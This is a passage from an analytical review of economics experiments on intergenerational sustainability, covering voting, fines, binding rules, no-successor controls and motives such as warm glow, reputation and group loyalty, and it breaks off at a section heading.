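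The simulation therefore doesn't give a precise estimate of how much of the benefit comes from the rule. The direct evidence that choices change under the rule is much stronger. With a known threshold, 52% of players held back when they decided alone, compared with 76% when they voted. The gap was similar in the 2014 experiment, where it appeared in the first generation, before anyone could have learned from earlier groups.

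### Why people propose less than they would take

Hauser and colleagues attribute the change in choices to conditional cooperators, players who hold back only if they expect enough others to do so. Such a player in the 2014 game might expect each of her four contemporaries to hold back with probability 0.68. Under individual choice, she needs all four to hold back, which has a 21% chance. Under median voting, she needs only two, because her own proposal makes a majority of three, and the chance of at least two is 90%. She can therefore think it worth proposing 10 units even if she is pessimistic about people in general.

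Balmford and colleagues looked for evidence of this by asking players to guess what each of the other four would do. Players took or proposed about 0.78 units more for each extra unit they expected the others to take on average. Under individual choice, players' decisions followed their guess about the group average, which determines whether the pool survives. Under voting, they followed the guess about the middle proposal more closely, though this result was weaker after accounting for the average.

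The pattern fits conditional cooperation, but it could also arise if players who had already decided to take 20 units guessed that everyone else would do the same, perhaps because that was comforting to believe. Players weren't paid for guessing correctly, so a convenient guess carried no penalty.

Expectations also do not explain the whole change, because players with the same expectations still chose noticeably lower amounts under voting. In Balmford and colleagues' statistical model, the size of this gap depends on what a player expects the others to take. Decisions under voting are an estimated 3.06 units lower for a player who expects the others to take nothing, and about 1.7 units lower for one who expects each of them to take 10.

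Part of the difference between individual choice and voting could come from the wording of the questions. In the 2014 experiment, the screen for individual choice asked, "How many units do you want to extract from the common pool?" The voting screen asked how many units the player would "propose should be extracted by each player", which comes close to asking what would be right for everyone. Someone might answer 15 to the first question and 10 to the second without caring any more about later users. Since the rule and the question changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

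### Fines for contemporaries

A binding vote requires an authority to enforce it, and there may be none for a problem such as climate change. Lohse and Waichman therefore tested whether players could discipline one another. After seeing what the other two had given to the group account, each player could pay 1 euro to reduce another's earnings by 3 euros, up to a limit of 6 euros per person. Players could not fine earlier or later groups.

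| | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Players who gave at least 5 euros | 68% | 79% |
| Sequences that reached the second generation | 5 of 17 (29%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Sequences that reached the third generation | 2 of 17 (12%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Sequences that reached the fourth generation | 0 of 17 | 3 of 18 (17%) |

The rise from 68% to 79% in the share of players willing to give 5 euros was not statistically significant, yet the share of possible later generations that received money more than doubled. If all three members must give, one unwilling player makes the group fail, so a small rise in willingness can have a large effect. A group succeeds 31% of the time when 68% of players are willing and 49% of the time when 79% are.

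It also suggests that a vote would have done better. If the students who played without fines had voted, with two of three members enough to decide, 76% of groups would have reached the threshold without anyone changing their mind. Fines also cost money for both the person imposing them and the person fined. Lohse and Waichman found that these costs cancelled out the gains, and average earnings did not differ significantly between the two versions.

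Players used fines almost only when their group had missed the threshold, and mainly against members who had given less than the others. In first groups that failed, 42% of players fined someone. In the final questionnaire, more than 90% gave a reason related to fairness towards later groups. Since no fine could help those groups, the players who paid to impose them were apparently punishing a wrong done to later users, which is different from valuing what later users receive.

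The threat of a fine also makes restraint harder to interpret. A selfish player who expects to lose more than 5 euros in fines is better off giving 5 euros at the start, just as a player who cares about later groups might. Probably few players faced a threat that large, since the average fine in first groups that failed was about 2 euros per member, though those who gave least would have paid more.

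### Rules that bind the next generation

Median voting restricts the generation that votes, but the next generation can still empty the pool. Halali and Perez (2025), in *Binding the future boosts intergenerational sustainability*, tested whether people would give up units to restrict their successors. In the experiment, described in Bar-Ilan University's *Binding the Future* (2024), five players formed a chain, with each player representing one generation. A player could take all 100 units and leave nothing for later players, or take 50 and let the pool refill. In one version, a player could also take 40 units and use 10 to stop the next player from taking everything. The next player could then only take 50, or take 40 and bind the player after.

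In the first generation, 35% took everything, 38% took 50 and 27% paid for the rule. When paying for the rule was an option, 48.5% of chains survived to the fourth generation, compared with 24.8% when it was not.

Having this option does not seem to have made the first players more restrained. Of these players, 65% left enough for the pool to refill. If three players in a row each do so with probability 0.65, the pool reaches the fourth player about 27% of the time, which is close to the figure for chains without the rule. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from preventing later players from taking too much. Bar-Ilan University also reports that later generations tended to keep using the rule once someone had started it, even though it cost them 10 units each time. Dengler and colleagues likewise found that players extracted less when they could pay to commit themselves to a policy.

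Halali and Perez describe the decision to pay as "long-sighted altruism". It reveals concern for players after the immediate successor, which an ordinary choice between 50 and 100 units cannot. A player who cared only about her immediate successor would take 50 units without paying the extra 10, because the payment only removes the successor's most profitable option.

Suppose that, without the rule, 35% of players take everything and the rest take 50. Binding the second player then lowers that player's average earnings by 17.5 units and raises the third player's by about 24. The combined gain of about 6 units is less than the 10 the first player spends. If she values everyone's earnings equally, she has a reason to pay only if she also counts the fourth and fifth players. But she may not value everyone equally. She might object to a successor taking the 50 units she gave up for the whole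 chain, and be willing to pay 10 to prevent it.

### What votes and individual choices reveal

Players in the 2014 experiment came from the same population and were randomly assigned to vote or choose individually, so the fuller pools under voting don't show that voters cared more about later users. A full pool after a vote means that at least three of the five players proposed 10 units or fewer, but when players chose individually, the pool could end up empty because one person took 20.

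The choices themselves are more informative, and voting removes an important ambiguity. A player who takes 20 units when deciding alone may expect her contemporaries to destroy the pool anyway. That expectation can't explain a proposal of 20 in a vote, because a proposal matters only when it decides the result. Someone who proposes 20 may still doubt that later generations will preserve what she leaves them, or may be putting her contemporaries' earnings first. More players proposed a sustainable amount than took one when deciding alone, so at least some of those who overused the pool would probably have preserved it under voting.

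On the other hand, a generous vote costs little on average. If a voter expects 88% of the others to hold back, there is about a 7% chance that they split two against two and leave the decision to her. Only in that case does she lose 10 units by proposing 10 instead of 20, so her average loss is 0.7 units, or about 3 cents. A player who takes 10 when deciding alone gives up 50 cents for certain. Even a voter with no concern for later users might accept a loss of 3 cents for the satisfaction of having proposed the decent thing. The 88% may therefore overstate how many people would make a real sacrifice, while the 68% may leave out people who would have made one if they had trusted the others.

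Individual choices also show how much a person is willing to give up. Balmford and colleagues give the example of five players who choose 3, 6, 8, 15 and 20 units when the threshold is 40. If these are individual choices, they add up to 52 and the pool is gone. The player who chose 3 took 5 units less than an equal share, perhaps to make up for somebody else. If the same numbers are votes, everyone receives 8 and the pool survives. The player who voted for 3 would have received the same amount by voting for 8.

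## Experiments that remove the other players or the later group

A generation may empty a shared pool because its members do not care about later users, or because they care but do not trust one another. Two changes to the game help distinguish these explanations. One is to make each generation a single person. That person has no contemporaries to be loyal to or worry about and decides alone whether the pool survives, so the only remaining conflict is between their own payoff and those of later users.

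The other change is the no-successor control, a version of the game in which nobody inherits the resource. A player's β then cannot affect their choices, so any remaining restraint must have another cause, such as loyalty to contemporaries, a habit of moderation or a misreading of the rules. If 70% of players hold back when someone inherits the pool and 60% do so when nobody does, the presence of later users accounts for only 10 of those 70 percentage points. This subtraction is valid only if the two versions are otherwise identical, which is difficult to arrange.

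### One player instead of three

Bayle and colleagues compared one-person and three-person generations at public science events in Montpellier in autumn 2024. In one version, 137 people each played as a whole generation and could take up to 60 units. In the other, 123 people played in trios and could take up to 20 units each. The threshold was 30 units in both. A unit was worth 15 cents to a lone player and 45 cents to a member of a trio, so a person who took half the maximum gave up €4.50 in either version.

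In the first generation, 97.8% of lone players took no more than half of their maximum, compared with 69.9% of trio members. In the middle generations, the figures were 96.4% and 76.4%. Bayle and colleagues estimate that the pool would serve an average of 4.7 of the five generations with one player in each, and 1.7 with three. The 1.7 estimate assumes slightly more restraint than they report, and the reported rates give about 1.6. When they simulated 10,000 sequences from the amounts that trio members chose, the average was 2.2, because some players took far less than 10 units and made up for others who took more.

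Trios have more ways to fail than lone players, but this explains little of the difference. Most of it came from people holding back less often when they had contemporaries. If trio members had held back as often as lone players did, the pool would have served an average of 4.2 generations.

The lone players and the trios were not perfectly matched. All 62 participants at the last event played in trios, and they made up half of all trio members. More than half of the lone players, but only a quarter of the trio members, came from two ocean-themed events, whose visitors may have been unusually keen on conservation. This probably doesn't explain the 28-point gap, because players' scores on two scales of environmental attitudes had no detectable relation to how much they took. The gap also remained when Bayle and colleagues left out children under 15, and when they left out everyone who made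 a mistake on the comprehension questions.

### How much trust restraint requires

To explain the gap, Bayle and colleagues model a trio member who cares about later users but is unsure of her contemporaries. Let z be the most she can take without destroying the pool, given what she expects the other two to take. If she expects them to take 20 units between them, z is 10. Let p be her estimate of the probability that the pool will survive if she limits herself to z. She assumes that later generations will have the same concern and the same doubts, so a unit for the next generation is worth βp to her, a unit for the one after that (βp)², and so on. If every later generation takes 30 units, their payoffs are worth 30βp/(1 − βp) to her in total. She could have 20 units by ignoring them, so she holds back if

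z + 30βp/(1 − βp) ≥ 20, which is the same as βp ≥ (20 − z)/(50 − z).

Suppose she expects the others to take 10 each. Then z is 10 and the right side is 10/40, or 0.25. If she is certain they will do so, a β of 0.25 is enough. If she instead expects them to take 25 units between them, she has to limit herself to 5, and the right side rises to 15/45, or one third. If she also sees only an even chance that her sacrifice will work, she needs a β of about 0.67. If she puts the chance at one in four, she needs a β of 1.33, which is higher than the model allows.

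A lone player needs a β of 0.5, but a trio member who trusts her contemporaries needs only half that, because she gives up 10 units instead of 30 to leave later users the same amount. Under the model, trios should therefore do better than lone players unless their members distrust one another.

It also implies that they distrust one another more than the facts justify. If each of the other two holds back with probability 0.7, both do so 49% of the time. A trio member who knew this would need a β of about 0.51, almost the same as a lone player, and so should have been about as willing to hold back. Bayle and colleagues cite research in which people overestimated how selfish others are, so excessive pessimism is plausible. But they didn't ask players what they expected the others to do, and they acknowledge that this prevents a direct test.

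### The same people with nobody to follow them

Bayle and colleagues take the 97.8% as a sign that concern for later users is high and widespread. Their appendix gives a reason to doubt this. When the same people chose for the last generation, which had no successors, nearly two thirds took no more than half of their maximum, even though what they left benefited no one, including their contemporaries.

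| Players who took no more than half of their maximum | First generation | Last generation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player per generation | 97.8% | 65% | 33 points |
| Three players per generation | 69.9% | about 63% | 7 points |

The presence of later users accounts for about a third of the restraint that lone players showed. The other players may also have cared about later users, but we can't tell from their choices, because they held back just as readily when there were no later users. They may have thought it wrong to use up a resource, or they may have kept to the limit of 30 that they had learned a few minutes earlier.

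Many lone players left more than any later user could benefit from. In the first generation, 62% took fewer than 30 units, although the pool would still have refilled to 60 if they had taken 30. Bayle and colleagues suggest that these people may have valued preservation for its own sake, misunderstood the rules or not cared about the money. Some visitors were reluctant to accept payment.

The differences in the last column are better evidence. About 35% of lone players took more than half when nobody would inherit the pool, but only 2% did when somebody would. Among trio members, the share fell only from about 37% to 30%. The other two players weakened people's response to later users rather than making them greedier in general, since lone players and trio members were almost equally likely to take more than half in the last generation.

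### Pessimists and players with an excuse

Bayle and colleagues conclude that people deplete the pool mainly because they fail to coordinate, not because they are indifferent to the future. They also offer another explanation, which they call "moral wiggle room". A player who cares only weakly about future users may tell herself that the other two players will preserve the pool, and take more than her share with a clear conscience, but a lone player doesn't have this excuse.

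Both explanations fit the table, but they involve opposite expectations. The pessimist takes more because she expects her contemporaries to take too much, while the player with an excuse takes more because she expects them to hold back, or finds it convenient to think they will. Without a record of what players expected, researchers have to use the players' choices as evidence.

Some of those choices count against pessimism as an explanation. A player who is sure that the pool is lost should take all 20 units, since taking only 15 gives up 5 units for nothing. Yet players clustered at 15 as well as at 20. Taking 15 makes more sense for a player who expects the others to take no more than 15 between them, or who wants more than her share but doesn't want to feel greedy.

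The results from the middle generations point the other way, because trio members held back more often there than in the first generation (76.4% against 69.9%, a statistically significant difference). A pool reaches a middle generation only if it has survived at least one group of three. This should reassure a pessimist, but it gives someone looking for an excuse more reason to think that others will take care of the pool. Players may also have wanted to pass on a favour they had received. Lone players showed no such increase, but 97.8% were already holding back, so there was almost no room for one.

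Balmford and colleagues found a link between players' choices and their unpaid guesses about others, which also supports pessimism about other players as an explanation. Distrust therefore probably explains a good part of the depletion in trios, but the contrast between beliefs and indifference is too simple. A player who uses the group as an excuse also cares about later users, since she would have held back if the decision had been hers alone, but her concern is weak enough to give way once she can share the responsibility.

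### A harvest that nobody inherits

More than twenty years earlier, Fischer and colleagues had paid players to predict what their contemporaries would do, with a bonus that shrank for each unit of error. They recruited 144 students around the law school and cafeteria of the University of Bonn and assigned 48 to each of three versions of the harvesting game. If everyone played the equilibrium, the stock shrank in the slow-growth version and grew by an eighth in the fast-growth version. In the no-successor version, every group of three started with the same stock regardless of what the previous group had done. The payoffs within a generation were otherwise identical.

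| Average units of effort | Slow growth | Fast growth | Nobody inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A player's own effort | 5.42 | 4.38 | 5.27 |
| Effort the player expected from each contemporary | 4.25 | 3.99 | 4.92 |
| How far the player stayed below the most profitable reply | 1.02 | 2.33 | 1.06 |

Players in the slow-growth version put in 5.42 units of effort, less than the equilibrium of 6. Players held back slightly more, putting in 5.27 units, when no group would inherit anything. Loyalty to contemporaries could therefore account for all the restraint in both versions, without any concern for later groups. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and with 48 players in each version, having successors could still have reduced effort by up to about 0.4 units. The restraint did not preserve the resource in the four slow-growth chains, where the fourth generation started with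 between 12% and 21% of the original stock.

Having successors did change what players expected of each other. In the slow-growth version, players with successors predicted less effort from their contemporaries than players without successors did. Almost two thirds of them put in more effort than they expected from the others, and their predictions were far too optimistic. Players apparently believed that having successors would make others hold back, but they did not hold back any further themselves.

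Fischer and colleagues suggest that players were concerned for later users but that their optimism cancelled this out, since a player in this game who expects restraint from others has a financial reason to take more. The last row of the table shows that, given what players expected, the most profitable effort averaged about 6.4 units in the slow-growth version and 6.3 in the version without successors. This difference is too small to have hidden much concern. It seems more likely that players were relying on others to do the saving, much like the player with an excuse in the Montpellier game.

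In the fast-growth version, players did cut back, by an average of 0.89 units compared with players who had no successors. This is odd if people want to treat generations equally, because the next group would have been richer than the present one even if everyone had played the equilibrium. Players who wanted to pass on exactly what they had received would have put in 7 units each. The actual players put in far less, which made their successors richer still. By the fourth generation, every fast-growth stock had more than doubled.

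### Groups with a target

A much larger control with no later group gave a clearer result. In *When money is not enough*, Testori and Lo Iacono (2026) ran the same experiment twice online, with 1,167 and then 1,093 people in the United States. Groups of four shared a pool of 100 units for ten rounds. In each round, every player took 11% of the pool, 5% or nothing, and the remainder then grew by 30%. If all four took 11%, the pool shrank by about 27% in that round. If all four took 5%, it grew by 4%.

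Some groups learned that a new group would inherit whatever they left, but that the new group could play only if at least 20 units remained after the tenth round. Other groups had no successors. In half the groups of each kind, players who chose 5% also earned a bonus equal to a third of what they took.

Without the bonus, groups with successors were 21.6 percentage points more likely to finish with at least 20 units in the first experiment and 21.2 points more likely in the second. The bonus alone raised the chance by 1.6 points in the first experiment and 13.7 in the second, but neither increase was statistically significant. Having children made no significant difference to players' choices.

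Groups with neither successors nor a bonus chose to take nothing in the early rounds more often than any other groups. They let the pool grow and then overwhelmingly switched to taking 11%. They were apparently saving for themselves, although an observer who saw only the first few rounds might have thought them the most considerate players in the experiment.

However, only groups with successors knew about the target of 20 units and saw after every round whether they were meeting it, so the effect of 21 points could come from the successors, the target or both. A target gives four strangers who cannot talk to one another a common aim, and they can use it to tell when they can take more and when they need to stop. They may also infer from it what the experimenters would like to see.

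Some evidence suggests that the target mattered. In the first experiment, having successors raised the share of 5% choices by about 11 percentage points and the bonus alone raised it by about 13, yet the groups with successors were far more likely to finish with 20 units. This is partly because they chose to take nothing slightly more often than the bonus groups did. They may also have held back when the pool was getting close to the target, which the bonus groups had no reason to do. The two kinds of group finished closer together in the second experiment, so the pattern is only suggestive. The last generation's choices in Montpellier are another reason for caution, because many of those players kept to a limit that no longer served any purpose.

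On the other hand, a player who cares about her successors has to know how much they need, so any version with successors should include some information about the target. The experiment lacks a comparison with groups that have no successors but see the same number and feedback. Those groups would earn less by stopping at 20 units and would help nobody, so seeing the number probably wouldn't produce the whole effect by itself. It could easily produce some of it, and we can't tell from the data how much.

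### Pollution left to another group

In Spiller and Bolle (2016), *Inter-Generational Thoughtfulness in a Dynamic Public Good Experiment*, students played in groups of four for 15 rounds, with no group target. Each round, a player divided 20 lab dollars between a green sector that returned 1.2 dollars for each dollar invested and a brown sector that returned 2. Each dollar in the brown sector also added a unit of pollution, which never cleared and cost every member of the group a sixteenth of a dollar in that round and each later one. Some groups learned that another group would inherit their pollution in a later session.

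Groups with successors left 14% less pollution, but they also earned 14% more, which makes the result hard to interpret. Until round 12, a group earns more by investing in the green sector. In the first three rounds even a selfish individual does, because the pollution from each brown dollar will cost her more than the extra 80 cents it brings in. Yet in those rounds players without successors put more than half of their money into the brown sector, compared with about 44% for players with successors. Hearing about a later group may have led people to think further ahead and make fewer mistakes about their own future.

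The last rounds provide a better test, because restraint there costs the group money. A brown dollar in round 14 brings its owner an extra 80 cents and costs the four group members a total of 50 cents. It then costs the four members of the next group a total of 3.75 dollars over their 15 rounds. In that round, players with successors invested an average of 14.0 dollars in the brown sector, significantly less than the 16.6 dollars invested by players without successors. In round 15 the averages were 15.9 and 16.7 dollars, and the difference was not significant. A player's own net gain from a brown dollar was by then about 74 cents, so a β of 0.2 would have been enough to make the green sector the better choice, but most of the money still went into the brown sector.

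### Moving the reward to later people

Another design keeps the same task and changes who gets the reward. *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet, 2013) describes a climate game that Jacquet ran with five colleagues. Six players received €40 each and had ten rounds in which to pay a total of €120 into a climate account. If they succeeded, the experimenters released a further €45 for each player. If they failed, they had a 90% chance of losing that money. Some groups would receive the €45 in cash the next day, and others seven weeks later. For the remaining groups, the experimenters would spend it on planting oak trees, which would mainly benefit people several decades later.

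The Max Planck Society (2013), in *People don't put a high value on climate protection*, gives the results.

| Use of the €45 | Groups that reached €120 | Average paid in by a group |
|---|---|---|
| Cash the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| Cash after seven weeks | 4 of 10 | €83 |
| Oak trees | 0 of 11 | €57 |

Manfred Milinski, who led the team, called the outcome a disaster. The fall from seven successes to none is too large to be chance, and it shows how much of the cooperation in the cash versions depended on the players' own gain. A player in the next-day version pays €20 to secure €45 for herself, which is a good deal for a selfish person who trusts her group. In the oak version she pays €20 and gets nothing back. Because the oak version removes the players' own reward and also adds one for later people, the fall does not measure indifference to them.

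Players in the oak version paid in an average of €9.50 each, almost a quarter of what they had, whereas a selfish player would have paid nothing. Jacquet reports that one group reached €116. These payments don't measure only concern for the people who would benefit from the trees, because the account funded a climate advertising campaign whether or not the group met its target.

In *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Hurlstone, Price and colleagues (2020) ran a similar game with 180 people at an Australian university. Cooperation again fell when the reward went to tree planting. It recovered when players read short messages about death, the powerlessness of future people and the sacrifices of earlier generations. The messages didn't change anyone's payoff, so the low payments in the tree version without messages can't be a fixed limit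 on what people will do for later generations.

### Why successors matter in some games and not in others

The climate game neither adds nor removes a later group, so it doesn't belong in a comparison of the no-successor controls. The other experiments produced quite different results.

| | Decisions by each player in one generation | What it takes to preserve the resource | Effect of having successors |
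|---|---|---|---|
| Bayle and colleagues, one player | One | Taking half of the maximum | 33 points more players hold back |
| Bayle and colleagues, three players | One | Taking half of the maximum between them | 7 points more players hold back |
| Fischer and colleagues, slow growth | One | Cutting effort from 6 units each to 2 | No significant difference |
| Fischer and colleagues, fast growth | One | Nothing, since the stock grows even at equilibrium | Effort 17% lower |
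| Testori and Lo Iacono, no bonus | Ten | Leaving 20 of 100 units | 21 to 22 points more groups succeed |
| Spiller and Bolle | 15 | No fixed limit | Pollution 14% lower |

Testori and Lo Iacono point out that earlier games usually required players to leave about half of the resource, and their own target was much easier to meet. All four players could take 11% in five of the ten rounds and 5% in the others, and still leave about 25 units. The group would also succeed if two players took 11% in every round and the other two always took 5%. In the 2014 game, one player who takes 20 units can undo the restraint of four others. A loose limit therefore has some of the same effect as a majority vote, because a few greedy players can't ruin the result for everyone.

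However, the lone players in Montpellier had to leave half of the pool, and nearly all of them did, so a strict limit alone is not enough to discourage people. Strictness seems to matter mostly when people play with contemporaries, because one person's sacrifice is then useless unless almost everyone else makes one too.

Holding back helps later generations more when the stock grows fast. In both of Fischer and colleagues' versions, a unit of withheld effort adds the same amount to the next generation's stock, but that extra stock then increases under fast growth and shrinks under slow growth. At the average effort levels that players chose, withholding one unit would return a total of about 0.71 times the current stock to the next three generations under fast growth and 0.26 times under slow growth. Someone who cared equally about later users in both versions would have had nearly three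 times as much reason to hold back in the fast one.

Players may not have reasoned so far ahead. Fischer and colleagues note that the payoff tables in the slow-growth version mostly showed the stock shrinking, which may have made restraint look futile. The effect of growth is also unsettled. According to Spiller and Bolle, a related experiment by Vespa found more cooperation when the resource recovered slowly.

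Successors mattered in Spiller and Bolle's experiment but not in the slow-growth game. Spiller and Bolle attribute this to how certain players were that another group would follow. Their own players knew one would, while Fischer and colleagues' players knew only that the chain would end at some point and that they might be the last group. Such doubt would weaken anyone's reason to hold back. But players in the fast-growth version had the same doubt and still responded to their successors, so it can't be the whole explanation.

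They also suggest that 15 rounds gave players more time to think about the consequences of their choices. But with more rounds, members of a group also benefit later from their own earlier restraint. News of a successor may then encourage cooperation that was already in the group's interest, as it seems to have done in the early rounds of the pollution game. What a group leaves at the end is more informative, because the group can no longer gain from holding back. By this standard, Testori and Lo Iacono's result is better evidence of concern than the 14% fall in pollution, because they measured what remained after the last round. However, only the groups with successors in their experiment had a target to aim for.

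## Concern for later people and other reasons for restraint

People who take less from a resource when someone will inherit it are responding to that person, though not necessarily out of concern. They may hope to use the resource again, enjoy giving, or want others to think well of them. One way to tell these motives apart is to change a single detail of the game and see whether people still take less.

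A player's concern for later users, β, is the amount of her own payoff that she would give up to raise a later user's payoff by one unit, with everything else about her situation unchanged. "Everything else" includes her own chance of being the later user, who is watching her, which group the later user belongs to and what the experimenter seems to want. Write c for what she gives up by holding back and G for the total gain she expects later users to get from it. She holds back if

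βG ≥ c.

Unlike a player with other motives, a player who acts on concern for later users responds to how much her restraint helps them. She is more willing to hold back if there are more later users or if each of them gains more, and she has no reason to do so if her sacrifice helps nobody.

| Motive | What should affect how much a player holds back |
|---|---|
| Concern for later users | How much later users gain, whoever they are |
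| Self-interest | Her own chance of using the resource again |
| Warm glow | The act of giving, with little regard to how many people gain or how much |
| Reputation | Whether people whose opinion matters to her will find out |
| Group loyalty | Whether later users belong to her own group |
| Preference for the largest total | Whether later users gain more than the present generation loses |
| Response to a role or suggestion | Cues about what other people expect of her |

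### A chance of getting the pool back

In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave some players a 50% chance of inheriting their own pool. They recruited 430 students in Singapore and put them in groups of five that each shared a pool of 100 points. A point was worth 50 Singapore cents, and each player could take up to 20 points. If a group took 50 points or fewer, the pool refilled completely. If it took more, the pool refilled to only 70% of its earlier size.

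Among players with a stake in the pool's future, 46% took 10 points or fewer, compared with 36% of those who knew they would not get the pool back. Self-interest can't explain the restraint of that 36%, and it doesn't fully explain the difference between the two groups. If a player can always take up to a fifth of the pool, saving it raises the most she can take next time from 14 points to 20. She gives up 10 points for a 50% chance at those 6 extra points, which is worth 3 points on average. Even if she had the same 50% chance again after every later round, her total expected gain would be at most 6 points. A purely selfish player who worked this out would take 20 points with or without the stake.

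The stake reduced a player's net loss from restraint from 10 points to about 7, which may have been enough to persuade players who already had another reason to hold back. It also gave the player's four contemporaries an expected total of 12 points, so loyalty to them may have contributed to the effect.

Background noise changed the result. Chang and colleagues had some groups play with a recording of a busy cafeteria, some with nature sounds, and some in silence. In silence, players with a stake took significantly less than players without one, but with the cafeteria recording they took more than players without one. Chang and colleagues suggest that the voices made players feel part of a crowd and therefore less confident that the pool would last, which would matter most to players saving for themselves. Players who had put their own earnings first in a separate test reacted more strongly,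 but the difference was not statistically significant. Each combination of stake and sound had only 14 or 15 groups, so the reversal needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

All but one of the groups overused the pool. The students then played a five-round version in which they could see how much their group had taken so far. The share who took 10 points or fewer in total fell to 11% among students with a chance of returning and 6% among those without, so the chance of returning did little to restrain students in this version.

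### Satisfaction from giving

Economists use the term warm glow for the satisfaction that a person gets from the act of giving, whatever good the gift does. Let w be the satisfaction a player gets from each unit she gives up, measured in units of her own payoff. She then holds back if

βG + wc ≥ c, which is the same as βG ≥ (1 − w)c.

If a pivotal player in the 2014 game gives her other reasons for restraint a weight (w) of 0.8, her concern for later people (β) needs to be only 0.01, instead of 0.05, for her to hold back. If w is 1 or more, she holds back even when nobody benefits.

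Sadrieh's game with one player in each generation is well suited to testing for warm glow. Fischer and colleagues report that the resource grew at different rates in different versions, and that a simple model of warm glow fitted the choices well. *Equity versus Warm Glow in Intergenerational Giving*, Sadrieh's paper on the experiment, reports that about half of the players maximised their own earnings. The rest gave up a constant amount across versions, although selfish play would have left successors poorer than the current player in some versions and richer in others. Players who wanted to treat generations equally would instead have given to poorer successors and taken from richer ones.

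In the three-player game of Fischer and colleagues, by contrast, players held back more when the stock grew fast and their restraint did later generations more good. Concern for later people predicts this, but constant warm glow does not. Fischer and colleagues call their results consistent with Sadrieh's, because neither experiment found that people tried to make generations equal. But the results differ on whether people give more when their gift does more good. Sadrieh's result probably deserves more weight on this question, since nobody in that game had to guess what contemporaries would do.

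Warm glow would also help explain why voting groups in the 2014 experiment preserved the pool almost as often when a lower continuation probability cut the expected gain to later users by more than half. But those voters may not have worked out the expected gain, so their choices don't show that they were indifferent to it.

A more direct test would have the experimenter promise to refill the pool whatever the players took. A player who cared only about later users would then take all 20 units, while one who enjoyed giving might still leave some. When people give less because someone else is giving, economists call it crowd-out. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, warn that a single measurement of crowd-out can't show how strong the warm glow is, because when people have both motives, the amount of crowd-out depends on how much others are already giving. An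 experimenter would therefore need to try several sizes of refill, including some that covered only part of what later users needed.

### What contemporaries will think

A good reputation is a reason for restraint only if somebody might notice. Most players in these games are anonymous and have no reputation to gain, but they may still act on habits from everyday life. Chang and colleagues found a possible sign of this. Among groups with no stake in the pool, those who heard the cafeteria recording took less than those who sat in silence, perhaps because the voices made them feel observed. But the groups who heard nature sounds did not differ significantly from the cafeteria groups, so any sound might have had the same effect.

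Restraint could also harm a person's reputation if contemporaries have to pay for it, as Inoue, Mifune and Saijo (2023) expected to find in *Positive reputation for altruism toward future generations*. In the intergenerational sustainability dilemma game, each group chooses between a larger payment and a smaller one that protects later groups' earnings. In their version, people in Japan imagined being in a pair whose leader decides for both. The leader can take ¥2,400 for the pair, which costs the next pair ¥600, or ¥1,800, which costs the next pair nothing. The leader then divides the money. The table gives the average ratings of the leader's character in the second of two surveys, which had 293 usable responses.

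| How the leader divided the money | Leader took ¥2,400 | Leader took ¥1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 4.56 | 5.35 |
| Equally | 5.55 | 5.89 |
| In the leader's own favour | 3.70 | 3.62 |

When the leader divided the money equally, protecting the next pair cost the rater ¥300, but the rater still rated the leader more highly. A leader who kept the larger share was not rated more highly for protecting the next pair. People expected a leader who took ¥1,800 to be slightly fairer to them, but this explained only a small part of the better rating. The money was imaginary, and people might be less forgiving of someone who had really cost them ¥300.

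Inoue and colleagues wanted to explain why about 70% of individuals leave enough for later groups in games like the one from 2014, whereas only about 30% of groups choose the sustainable option in the dilemma game. They suspected that people feared a bad reputation if their restraint cost contemporaries money, but the surveys suggest otherwise. The cost to contemporaries is an unlikely explanation in any case, because restraint also reduced other voters' earnings in the 2014 game, and 88% of voters still held back. The games also differ in that groups in the dilemma game usually talk before they choose, and a selfish choice reduces the next group's payment without wiping it out.

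Some people may care more about how later generations will remember them. Zha, Li and Zhang (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation on Pro-Environmental Decision-Making*, separate the wish to be remembered from the wish to have a lasting effect. They asked 505 people in China about both wishes, and then how much of a 10-yuan fee they would donate in a task that stressed the well-being of future generations. Donations correlated at 0.28 with the wish to have an effect and at 0.17 with the wish to be remembered. Both correlations are modest, and wanting to have a lasting effect is partly a wish about oneself. Still, people who gave more seemed to be thinking more about what their gift would do than about being thanked for it.

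### Successors from one's own group

Concern in the strict sense doesn't depend on who the later user is. Imada, Inoue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* by sorting 1,393 people into two nearly meaningless groups, according to whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each person chose to take either 3,600 points or 2,700. Taking the larger amount reduced a future participant's options by 900 points.

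In their second study, 1,781 people in Japan imagined making the same choice for Japanese successors, Chinese successors or successors of unknown nationality.

| Share who chose the sustainable option | Same group | Group unknown | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste in paintings, with points at stake | 58% | 49% | 41% |
| Nationality, with imaginary points | 54% | 42% | 27% |

A shared taste in paintings was enough to change the result by 17 percentage points, so part of the restraint in these studies was loyalty to a group that includes people who come later. Loyalty can't explain the 41% who protected a successor from the other group, or the 27% in the second study who protected a Chinese successor. These people may have valued all successors but given more weight to their own group. In the formula, a person can have one β for successors in her own group and a smaller β for everyone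 else.

The 49% in the middle column can't be taken as a measure of concern either. A person who counts one successor gives up 900 points so that the successor can have 900 more, and she needs a β of 1 to justify it. It's hard to believe that half the participants cared as much about a stranger as about themselves. Two thousand points were also worth only a pound, and only one participant in ten received a bonus, so the sustainable option cost an expected 4.5 pence, and a little warm glow would be enough to motivate it.

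After the decision, Imada and colleagues asked people how they had felt about future participants. Those with a successor from their own group reported feeling more responsible, which statistically accounted for their higher rate of sustainable choices in the first study and partly accounted for it in the second. In the paintings study, people with a successor from the other group reported caring less about what future participants would think of them. But people who had just given up 900 points for someone may describe themselves as responsible because they made that choice, so these answers don't establish why they made it.

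### The largest total

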